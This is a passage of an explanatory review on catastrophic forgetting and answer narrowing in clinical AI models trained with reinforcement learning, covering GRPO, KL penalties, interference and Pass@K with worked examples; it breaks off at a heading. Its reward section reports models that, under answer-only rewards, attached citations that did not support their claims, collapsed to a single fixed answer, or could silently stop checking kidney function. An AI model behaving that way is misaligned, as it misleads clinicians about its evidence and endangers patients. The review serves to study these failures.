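# Catastrophic forgetting in clinical models trained with reinforcement learning

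## How clinical models are trained and what forgetting means

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities that occurs when a neural network trains on something new. It matters in medicine because developers build clinical models in stages. A model first learns from text, images and patient records. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can improve the abilities that the score measures while damaging others, such as flagging cases with too little information for a diagnosis.

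Three kinds of clinical model are trained this way. Text models answer questions, take histories and draft notes. Vision-language models (VLMs) read images as well as text. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) reviews their use in writing reports on scans and answering clinicians' questions about them. Treatment policies recommend an action, such as a drug dose, based on a patient's condition, and often learn from hospital records. The training recipes overlap. *MedMO* (2026), a VLM for medical images, is trained in four stages, the last of which is RL. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to imitate about 100,000 examples and then 1,000 more, before RL against a simulation of how patients' conditions change.

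The problem is older than language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites McCloskey and Cohen, who described "catastrophic interference" in networks that learn tasks in sequence in 1989, and a 1999 article by French. A network stores old and new material in the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Letting the weights change freely helps the network learn quickly but overwrites old material, while restricting the changes preserves that material but limits new learning. Hetherington and Seidenberg questioned in 1989 whether the interference should be called catastrophic, and researchers of that period found that lost associations could return, sometimes after training on unrelated ones.

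### One model, stage by stage

Baichuan-M2, a medical text model with 32 billion weights, is a useful example because its paper describes each training stage in detail (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025). The team began with Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model. Pretraining had already set all of that model's weights by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of unlabelled text.

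The team then continued pretraining on medical textbooks, clinical monographs, drug databases, treatment guidelines and de-identified patient records, mixing medical, general and mathematical text in the ratio 2:2:1. The model learned to predict the next token on the medical text, as before. To guard against forgetting before any RL began, the developers trained it on the general and mathematical text only with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

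Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates given answers. From a pool of more than 4 million examples the team kept 2 million, about a fifth of them medical, and went through them twice. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, write the quantity that SFT minimises, for a question $q$ with reference answer $o$, as

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

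Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the reference answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. SFT therefore pushes the model most strongly towards wording it would rarely produce on its own.

RL came last, in three rounds. The model practised first on mathematics, programming and medical questions with one definite answer, then on open medical questions, and finally in conversations with a simulated patient. It now learned from scores on its own attempts instead of being trained to reproduce reference answers. After the first round, the team saw clear gains in diagnosis and treatment planning and smaller gains on medical knowledge questions. This fits the account in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in which continued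 pretraining supplies knowledge, SFT teaches a basic way of reasoning, and RL refines it.

Developers usually train clinical models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Chen and colleagues argue, based on earlier work, that each change of objective and data can add to forgetting. They trained their own medical models with RL alone.

### What the reward measures

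A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer or action. A reward is the numerical score that an answer from the policy receives during training. Clinical developers use two main kinds of reward.

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. *MEDCALC-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains models on clinical calculations such as kidney function and drug doses, and part of the reward depends on whether the answer falls within a set interval around the true value. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) gives 1 point if the model correctly judges a statement from clinical guidelines as true or false and writes at least 50 words of reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

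A rubric reward comes from a grader model that checks the answer against a list of clinical points. For *Baichuan-M2*, doctors gave each point in the seed rubrics a weight between −10 and 10, and a second model learned to write such lists for new cases. On 100 cases, its lists matched the experts' choices 92.7% of the time, but the comparison was lenient. Another language model was the judge, and two points counted as a match if they concerned the same dimension of quality. When a point described bad behaviour, the grader tended to judge whether the answer was good instead of whether it contained that behaviour, so the team wrote separate instructions for positive and negative points. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on the successor model, adds a separate check of individual medical claims against outside sources, because a single overall score can reward fluent but false statements.

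### The GRPO objective, term by term

Most of these models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

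- $G$ is the number of answers sampled for one question, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and samples.
- $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample.
- The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability much in a single update.
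- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model (the model just before RL began), and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Suppose the model is asked which of four electrolyte disorders spironolactone, a diuretic, can cause. It answers eight times. It correctly picks hyperkalaemia twice and picks a wrong option five times. In the remaining answer, it picks no option and asks for the patient's blood results. The reward is 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

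| Sampled answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1 asks for blood results | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the other six. The check compares only the chosen option, so the request for more information scores the same as a wrong answer. *Baichuan-M2* does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be the figures in the third column.

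If all eight answers had been right, or all wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The standard deviation would also have been zero, so *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.

Clipping restrains each update but doesn't limit the model's total distance from its starting point. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a correct answer's probability has risen by 20% in an update, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. But the next update uses fresh samples and measures change from the new probability, so ten successive rises of 20% multiply the probability by about six.

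Only the last term of the objective deals with that distance. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they are equal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model is given a case with a missing test result and has only two possible answers, "give a diagnosis" and "ask for the test". The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After RL, the policy gives 0.9 to the diagnosis and 0.1 to asking for the test. The divergence of the new policy from the starting model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the starting model from the new policy is about 0.51, so the order of the two distributions matters.

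A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled answers. For each one it computes $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the answer's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. In the example, this gives 0.14 for a diagnosis and 2.39 for a request for the test. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, 0.9 and 0.1, these values average to 0.37, which is the exact divergence. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in general, the estimate is correct on average and never negative.

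Clinical developers disagree about whether to use the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues kept it, *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero and relied on clipping, and the Baichuan-M2 team removed it so that it would not limit reward gains.

### Measuring what a model has lost

The new task is what the model is being trained on, and prior tasks are everything it could do before that training. Forgetting is a drop in scores on prior tasks from the starting model to the trained one, with both tested on the same questions and with the same settings. A high score for the trained model doesn't rule out forgetting, because the starting model may have scored higher.

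Averages conceal much of it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count single questions: those right before training and wrong afterwards are forgotten, and those that go the other way are gains. They also correct for guessing. On questions with $k$ options, the share that luck alone would turn from right to wrong is

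$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}})$$

where $a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right before RL and 700 after, having lost 150 and gained 50. The average has dropped by 10 points. Raw forgetting is 15%, luck accounts for 2%, and 13% remains. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, none of them specifically clinical, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, so the word "catastrophic" often overstates what happens.

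A model's average score can rise even as its score in one category falls. Wang and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion weights on clinical calculations. It scored 12.5% before any medical training, 40.7% after SFT alone, and 51.3% after SFT and GRPO. On severity scores, one of seven categories, the corresponding results were 16.3%, 8.8% and 8.8%. This evidence is weak because the increments between scores in that category suggest it has about 80 questions, so the drop is only about six answers. The drop also appeared after SFT alone, so RL may not be the cause.

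Four things can be lost, and each needs its own test.

Medical facts, such as which drugs interact, are the easiest to check with short questions. Reasoning skill is the ability to draw a conclusion from findings. *Taming the Implicit* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, gives examples from successive rounds of RL. In some, the model's reasoning no longer agreed with its final answer, and in others the model stopped recognising particular medical targets.

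Instruction following means keeping to the requested format, length and role, and its loss can be mistaken for a loss of facts. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model trained further on code may answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

Safety behaviour includes sending emergencies to hospital, asking for missing information, and declining to answer when information is missing or the request is unsafe (abstention). HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by 262 doctors, scores some of these behaviours separately. *Baichuan-M2* reports scores of 74.6 for emergency referrals and 55.8 for seeking context. A model could get worse at both without forgetting any medical facts.

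### Gone, or no longer brought out

After RL, a model can give a wrong answer because the knowledge is gone from its weights or because it no longer uses knowledge it still has. The patient gets the same wrong answer either way, but the remedies differ. Another prompt or a little retraining may recover knowledge that is still in the weights, but the model has to be taught again if the knowledge is gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that in many measured losses the model still has the knowledge, but early training on a new task has disrupted how it applies that knowledge to the old one.

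The basic test is to ask again under conditions that make recall as easy as possible. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a model the original text up to the point where the fact appears, then have it complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. If it succeeds in more than half of its gradable attempts, they count the fact as stored. They then ask about the same fact in four other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but such models failed to recall 25–33% of them when they didn't reason before answering. Because models can have trouble recalling much of what they store, a tester has to run the same check on the starting model before attributing recall failures to RL.

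In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token, while a random token lowered accuracy. The hint reveals part of the answer, or all of it on a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, so a correction is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than an unaided completion.

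Brief retraining avoids that leak if the tester retrains the model on a few old questions and then tests it on others. A few examples about heart drugs cannot teach the doses of antibiotics, so if the model recovers those doses too, they were still in the weights. All these tests are more convincing when they recover a fact than when they don't, because a fact that fails to reappear may be gone or may need a prompt that nobody tried.

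Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the cause of forgetting directly. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small general language model, on new facts, and its recall of old ones collapsed. When they removed the strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix, the model recovered most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In their account, training on new facts first shifts the model's internal states for all old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model favours the new answers. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly, and these do erase the old facts. The experiment used one pretrained model, general facts and training by imitation, so it is still unknown how much each process contributes to forgetting in a clinical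 model after RL.

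## How a reward update overwrites knowledge the reward does not test

All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update that raises the reward on one question can worsen the answer to another. Researchers call this interference. The GRPO objective averages only over the training questions. If a drug interaction never comes up in those questions, the objective has no term for it, and nothing in the gradient (the direction of change that raises the objective fastest) keeps the model's answer about it correct. Even the KL penalty, when developers keep it, penalizes changes from the starting model only on answers to training questions.

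### An example with two weights

Take a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that chooses between answers A and B. It computes a score $s$ and gives A the probability

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

which is the logistic function. On an old question, where A is correct, the score is $w_2$ alone. On a new question, where B is correct, it is $w_1+w_2$. The weights start at $w_1=0$ and $w_2=2$, so A has a probability of 0.88 on both questions.

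Training now gives a reward of 1 for B on the new question and 0 for A. The expected reward $J$ is the probability of B, and it depends on both weights in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_2}=-\sigma(s)\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big),\qquad s=w_1+w_2$$

At the start this derivative is about −0.105 for each weight, so the first update lowers both weights equally, as does every later update. For the probability of B to reach 0.95, the score on the new question has to fall from 2 to −2.94, a drop of 4.94, with each weight contributing half.

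| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0 | −2.47 |
| $w_2$ | 2 | −0.47 |
| Probability of A on the new question | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Probability of A on the old question | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The model now prefers the wrong answer to the old question, though no reward ever concerned it.

The model could have learned the new answer and kept the old one. With $w_1=-4.94$ and $w_2=2$, it would give B a probability of 0.95 on the new question and still give A 0.88 on the old one. But the reward depends only on the sum of the weights, so it doesn't favor that pair over others with the same sum, and training follows the shortest path, which lowers both weights. If the training set had included the old question, with a reward for A, training would have pushed $w_2$ back up and lowered $w_1$ further instead.

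### Which old answers an update damages

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the general rule. Let $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model's loss on old questions (lower is better) and $L_{\mathrm{new}}$ its loss on the new ones. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}$$

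The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step makes the model worse on the old questions if the dot product is negative and better if it is positive. The dot product is zero if the two tasks depend on entirely different weights.

For RL, $L_{\mathrm{new}}$ can be the negative expected reward. In the two-weight example, the gradient of the old loss is then (0, −0.119) and that of the new loss is (0.105, 0.105), so their dot product is −0.0125. By the rule, a first step with $\eta=1$ should therefore raise the old loss by 0.0125, and the exact rise is 0.013.

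Yang and colleagues tested the rule on several benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly, then counted how many of the questions it had previously answered correctly it now got wrong. Among the previously correct questions with a negative product, they compared the third that conflicted most with the new material with the third that conflicted least. On MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 46.0% of the first group and 1.2% of the second. The contrast was similar in three other models, but LLaMA3.2 3B forgot 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second.

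Part of the contrast may come from low confidence. When a model gives the right answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives, the gradient for that question is larger, which makes the question more likely to fall in the strong-conflict group. Such answers are also the easiest to overturn. The conflict was widespread within the networks. On MedQA, between 51% and 76% of the weights in each model individually had a negative product.

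The approximation holds for any small step, including an RL step, but the percentages do not apply to RL because these models learned by imitation. A GRPO step is computed from the model's own answers, and it may conflict with old knowledge more or less than a step towards reference answers would.

### Why knowledge on nearby topics suffers most

If shared weights cause the damage, the losses should be greatest where old and new material have most in common. *Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* (NeurIPS 2025) found this pattern in LLaMA and Qwen models that were taught new medical knowledge through supervised fine-tuning. The models were most likely to lose knowledge close to the new material in meaning or topic, while unrelated knowledge was barely affected. Existing protective methods did little to prevent this kind of loss. This suggests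 that a model trained on new guidance about one anticoagulant is most at risk of losing its knowledge of the others, a loss that a test of general knowledge could easily miss.

The pattern of forgetting may depend on how freely training can change the model. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA, then tested it on 57 academic subjects. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Forgetting depended on the topic only when the rank was above a threshold, and was about equal across subjects below it. Their account is still tentative because they list several validation checks as future work.

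Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, directly varied how closely new names resembled real ones, using invented geography instead of medicine. They taught a small Qwen model which countries up to a million made-up places belong to. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers.

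In another experiment with 10,000 new facts, the researchers made some names partly random. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
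| Recombined names, two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined names, one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Every row of the table adds the same number of new facts, and the model had never seen any of them. The result is therefore hard to explain by saying that the model runs out of space, or that training on unfamiliar facts simply teaches it to guess.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the network as a memory that links a vector for each subject, its key $k$, to an answer. When the model learns that subject $j$ has answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

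$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

Here $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first product gives the strength of the push towards $y$. The second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which determines how much of the push reaches the old subject. An old answer changes once the accumulated pushes exceed its lead over the next-best answer, so a fact with a large lead survives more training than one with a small lead.

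The two-weight example works the same way. The new question's key is (1, 1) because it uses both weights, and the old question's key is (0, 1). The overlap between the two keys is 1, and the new key's overlap with itself is 2, so the old score fell half as far as the new one (2.47 compared with 4.94).

All of this evidence about topic comes from supervised training, so extending it to RL is an inference. Some of it probably carries over, because a model's internal representations of two related drugs overlap however it is trained. But RL may introduce fewer of the unfamiliar facts that trigger forgetting. In another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on old facts dropped by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar ones, and stayed stable when it trained only on facts it already knew. GRPO reinforces answers that the model itself produces, and the model learns nothing from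 a question it always gets wrong, so GRPO probably adds few unfamiliar facts. Settling this would take a clinical RL run followed by a test on old questions sorted by how close they are to the training topics.

### Circuits before and after training

A circuit is the set of parts of a network that carry out a given computation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines how training changes a circuit in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion weights. The researchers trained the model on science questions by SFT, then trained it further with a variant of GRPO that had no KL penalty.

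Their circuits consist of attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that matter for a chemistry question, the researchers altered the question, for instance by changing the molecule. They then ran the model on the original question while replacing some heads' outputs with those from the altered version. Each head $h$ has a mask value $m_h$ between 0 (keep the original output) and 1 (replace it). An optimiser searches for a small set of replacements that moves the model to the altered question's answer, and the replaced heads form the circuit.

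The study defines a head as vulnerable if SFT weakens its role more than RL does:

$$m_h^{\mathrm{SFT}}<m_h^{\mathrm{RL}}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin. The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. After SFT the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL it had about 296 and included 68%. Chance would account for much of this overlap. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. RL's advantage remains after this correction, but the circuit after SFT resembles the original little more than a random selection would.

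The researchers also found almost no correlation between how much the original model relied on a head and how far training shifted that head's mask value (−0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL). This fits the interference account, in which the update does not specifically protect important parts of the model.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model also kept more of its prior abilities than the SFT model, although its answers had moved further from the original model's by KL divergence. They suggest that preserved circuits may explain this, but the evidence is indirect. They identified the circuits using chemistry questions, which resemble the new task, rather than tests of the abilities the models lost. They also counted heads as vulnerable only if they fared worse under SFT, so their analysis could not identify heads that RL damages more. Finally, RL started from the SFT model, so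 the higher overlap after RL suggests that it brought some original heads back into use. This is weak evidence of what RL would do to a model that had not been fine-tuned.

Attention heads may also be the wrong place to look for lost medical facts. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned 1% of the unfamiliar facts when they trained only its attention layers, and 94% when they trained only its feed-forward layers, the other main component. Training only the feed-forward layers also made the model forget as many old facts as full training did. Rojas Nunez and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the feed-forward layers and studied a single model.

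### What a reward for the correct option leaves out

Even when a question is in the training set, the reward can leave part of its answer untested. Suppose a training question asks which anticoagulant suits a patient, and the reward is 1 for the right drug and 0 otherwise. An answer that only names the right drug gets the same reward as one that also says that the dose depends on kidney function and that a recent blood test is missing.

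The effect on the extra sentences then depends on which answers contain them. Suppose the model samples eight answers, four of them correct, so that each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the kidney warning appears in two correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantages cancel out. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, they add up to −2, and the update makes the warning rarer even though the reward doesn't test for it. This can happen by chance in a group of eight. It will happen regularly if cautious answers are less likely to commit to an option, which is one way that reward training can make a model abstain less often. A rubric reward with a point for the kidney warning would distinguish correct answers that include it from those that don't, but it protects only the items in the rubric.

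In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured such a loss in a medical model built on Qwen2.5-7B. The model searches guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts before it answers, and lists its evidence with citations. It first learned to do this through SFT on 38,000 examples filtered for correct answers and supported claims. The researchers then ran two versions of RL, one of which rewarded only the correct answer. The other gave credit for a correct answer only if the cited sources supported every claim in the evidence list, and added smaller terms for the quality of the evidence and the searches.

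| | After SFT | RL, answer only | RL, answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four medical benchmarks | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims with no citation or an unsupportive one | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Match with doctors' lists of key evidence (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| HealthBench safety score | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The safety score hardly changed, and a combined quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the fall in factual support. The paper gives the example of a model that recommends the right heart drug but claims it reduces events by 38%, when the reduction in the trial was 14%. A doctor who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative.

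When irrelevant documents replaced the retrieved ones, the model trained on answers alone lost only 5 points of accuracy, while the version that also had to support its claims lost 17. This indicates that the first model was answering largely from memory and attaching citations afterwards. Answering this way is easier than reading the evidence and earned the same reward, which would explain why the habit faded.

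This is the clearest measured case of an incomplete clinical reward wearing away something that earlier training had taught. Both RL versions started from the same SFT model, so the difference between them comes from the reward and not from RL itself. However, a language model judged whether sources supported the claims, although its judgments agreed well with doctors' checks. An unsupported claim can also still be true. The researchers note that the better reward's support check may miss an omitted caveat.

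*Clinical-R1 (2025)* reports a similar weakness in a smaller model. Ordinary GRPO reduced some errors in the final answer, but the model still dismissed alternative diagnoses in generic terms and made statements the case did not support, because the reward did not require links to the evidence.

Behaviour that the reward ignores can decline or improve by chance. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a vision-language model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model used the checklist to judge one sentence from a report, and the reward depended on that verdict. During training, the system entered every finding missing from the checklist as absent, so the reward was the same whether the model marked a finding absent or left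 it out. The model listed 10.4 findings on average before RL, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after three runs that differed only in their random seed.

Omissions like these matter because a reader may not know how to interpret them. On one set of checklists, Vosoughi and colleagues gave several checking models correct statements that a finding was absent, in cases where the checklist did not mention that finding. One model accepted 1% of the statements and another accepted 97%.

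*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents (2026)*, a study of models trained on simulated clinical tasks, warns that a model reviewing repeat prescriptions could learn to ask fewer questions and silently stop checking kidney function or contraindications. A clinician who saw only the final recommendation might not notice, because most patients would get the same one with or without the check.

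## How reward training narrows the range of answers a model gives

Even a reward that scores every answer correctly can narrow the range of answers a model gives. GRPO trains a model only on answers sampled from that model, and common answers are sampled more often than rare ones. RL tends to make frequent correct answers more frequent, while rare correct answers may become rarer. Researchers call this sharpening. A sharpened model is right more often on its first attempt, but it may no longer give some correct answers that the starting model occasionally gave.

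### A rare diagnosis in eight samples

For example, a patient's high blood pressure might resist treatment because of a phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. The starting model gives this diagnosis with a probability of 5% and otherwise names a more common cause. The probability that all eight samples in a group miss the right diagnosis is $0.95^8$, or 66%. All eight answers then score 0, so nothing reinforces the right diagnosis. In the remaining third of groups, the right diagnosis usually appears once and gets an advantage of +2.65, so training on this question alone would eventually make it common.

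Most other patients with similar symptoms have a more common cause, and training raises the probability of that answer for them. Because of interference, this can also lower the probability of the correct, rare diagnosis for this patient. Once that probability has fallen to 1%, the diagnosis is missing from 92% of groups, so training has few chances to raise it again.

Groups without a signal are common in practice. *GRASP* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to give short answers about medical images, sampling eight answers per question. In the first pass through the data, the answers in about four in five groups were all correct or all incorrect.

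Sampling can also favour one correct answer over another to the same question. Suppose two tests are equally acceptable next steps, but the model proposes one far more often. A typical group might contain the common correct test five times, wrong tests three times and the rare correct test not at all. The table shows the effect of one GRPO update with step size 1 in a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score.

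| Answer | Reward if sampled | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct test | 1 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Rare correct test | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wrong tests | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The rare test's probability falls by a fifth, although choosing it would have earned the full reward. Its score hasn't changed, but the common test now has a larger share of the total probability.

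Entropy, $H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer. In this example, it drops from 0.82 to 0.62 in one update. Developers usually track the entropy of the next token instead, and call a steep, lasting fall "entropy collapse". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL runs, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the agent stopped exploring.

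### Measuring the range with Pass@K

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, its average over $N$ questions is

$$\mathrm{Pass@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^K\big)$$

Suppose a test has one common case and one rare case. The starting model gets the common case right 60% of the time and the rare case 5% of the time. After RL, those rates are 95% and 0.5%. Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single sample, rises from 33% to 48%. Pass@64 falls from 98% to 64%, because the starting model nearly always finds the rare diagnosis within 64 samples and the trained model usually doesn't.

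In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

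### Twelve medical imaging tasks

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in medicine in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* They compared three models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM that served as the base; OctoMed, trained on medical examples with SFT; and QoQ-Med, which had medical RL training. They tested the models on MedMNIST, a collection of twelve image classification tasks, which they turned into multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy using each model's most likely answer and Pass@K using up to 16 samples.

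The table gives accuracy on six of the tasks, with the scores that random guessing would earn.

| Task (options) | Base | QoQ-Med | OctoMed | Guessing, one answer | Guessing, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound (2) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 79.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Retinal scans (4) | 32.6 | 28.7 | 82.8 | 25 | 99 |
| Skin lesions (7) | 33.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 14 | 92 |
| Blood cells (8) | 13.2 | 14.0 | 76.0 | 13 | 88 |
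| Colon tissue (9) | 26.5 | 34.1 | 64.5 | 11 | 85 |
| Abdominal organs (11) | 14.4 | 10.9 | 18.7 | 9 | 78 |

QoQ-Med was less accurate than the base model on seven of the twelve tasks, while OctoMed was more accurate on all twelve. QoQ-Med also often had a lower Pass@K than the base model. Jeddi and colleagues take this as a sign of sharpening, accompanied in some cases by a narrower range of questions the model can solve.

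The last column of the table weakens that interpretation. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random has a Pass@16 of 99%, while a model that gives the same answer each time it is asked a question has a Pass@16 no higher than its accuracy. A fall in Pass@K on such questions may therefore mean only that the model has stopped guessing.

The loss on skin images probably arose where the model turns its image encoder's output into an answer, not in the encoder itself. Jeddi and colleagues froze each model's image encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on its output. On skin images, the classifier scored 65.2% with the base model's encoder and 69.6% with QoQ-Med's, although QoQ-Med's own answers were less accurate. QoQ-Med's encoder therefore still carried the information needed to tell the lesions apart.

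The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because QoQ-Med differs from an ordinary VLM in several other ways. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on 2.61 million examples from 33 datasets, added an encoder for heart traces, and taught it to draw boxes around important parts of an image. Their RL method was a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to rare and difficult kinds of data. OctoMed learned from different data, so its lead over QoQ-Med doesn't isolate the effect of SFT either.

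Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 8.3% on breast images for the same 7B base model that scored 55.0% in the other study. Random guessing would score about 50%, so most of the answers behind the 8.3% score probably failed because of their format.

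Their RL results on breast images also show how a model's score can improve while its range of answers narrows. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, scored 26.92% before training and 73.07% after GRPO. The test set has 156 images, 114 of them without cancer, so a model would score 26.92% by always answering "malignant" and 73.08% by never answering it. Four versions of the RL training ended on exactly 73.07%, which suggests that the model had swapped one fixed answer for the other and would now miss every cancer.

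### Widening before sharpening

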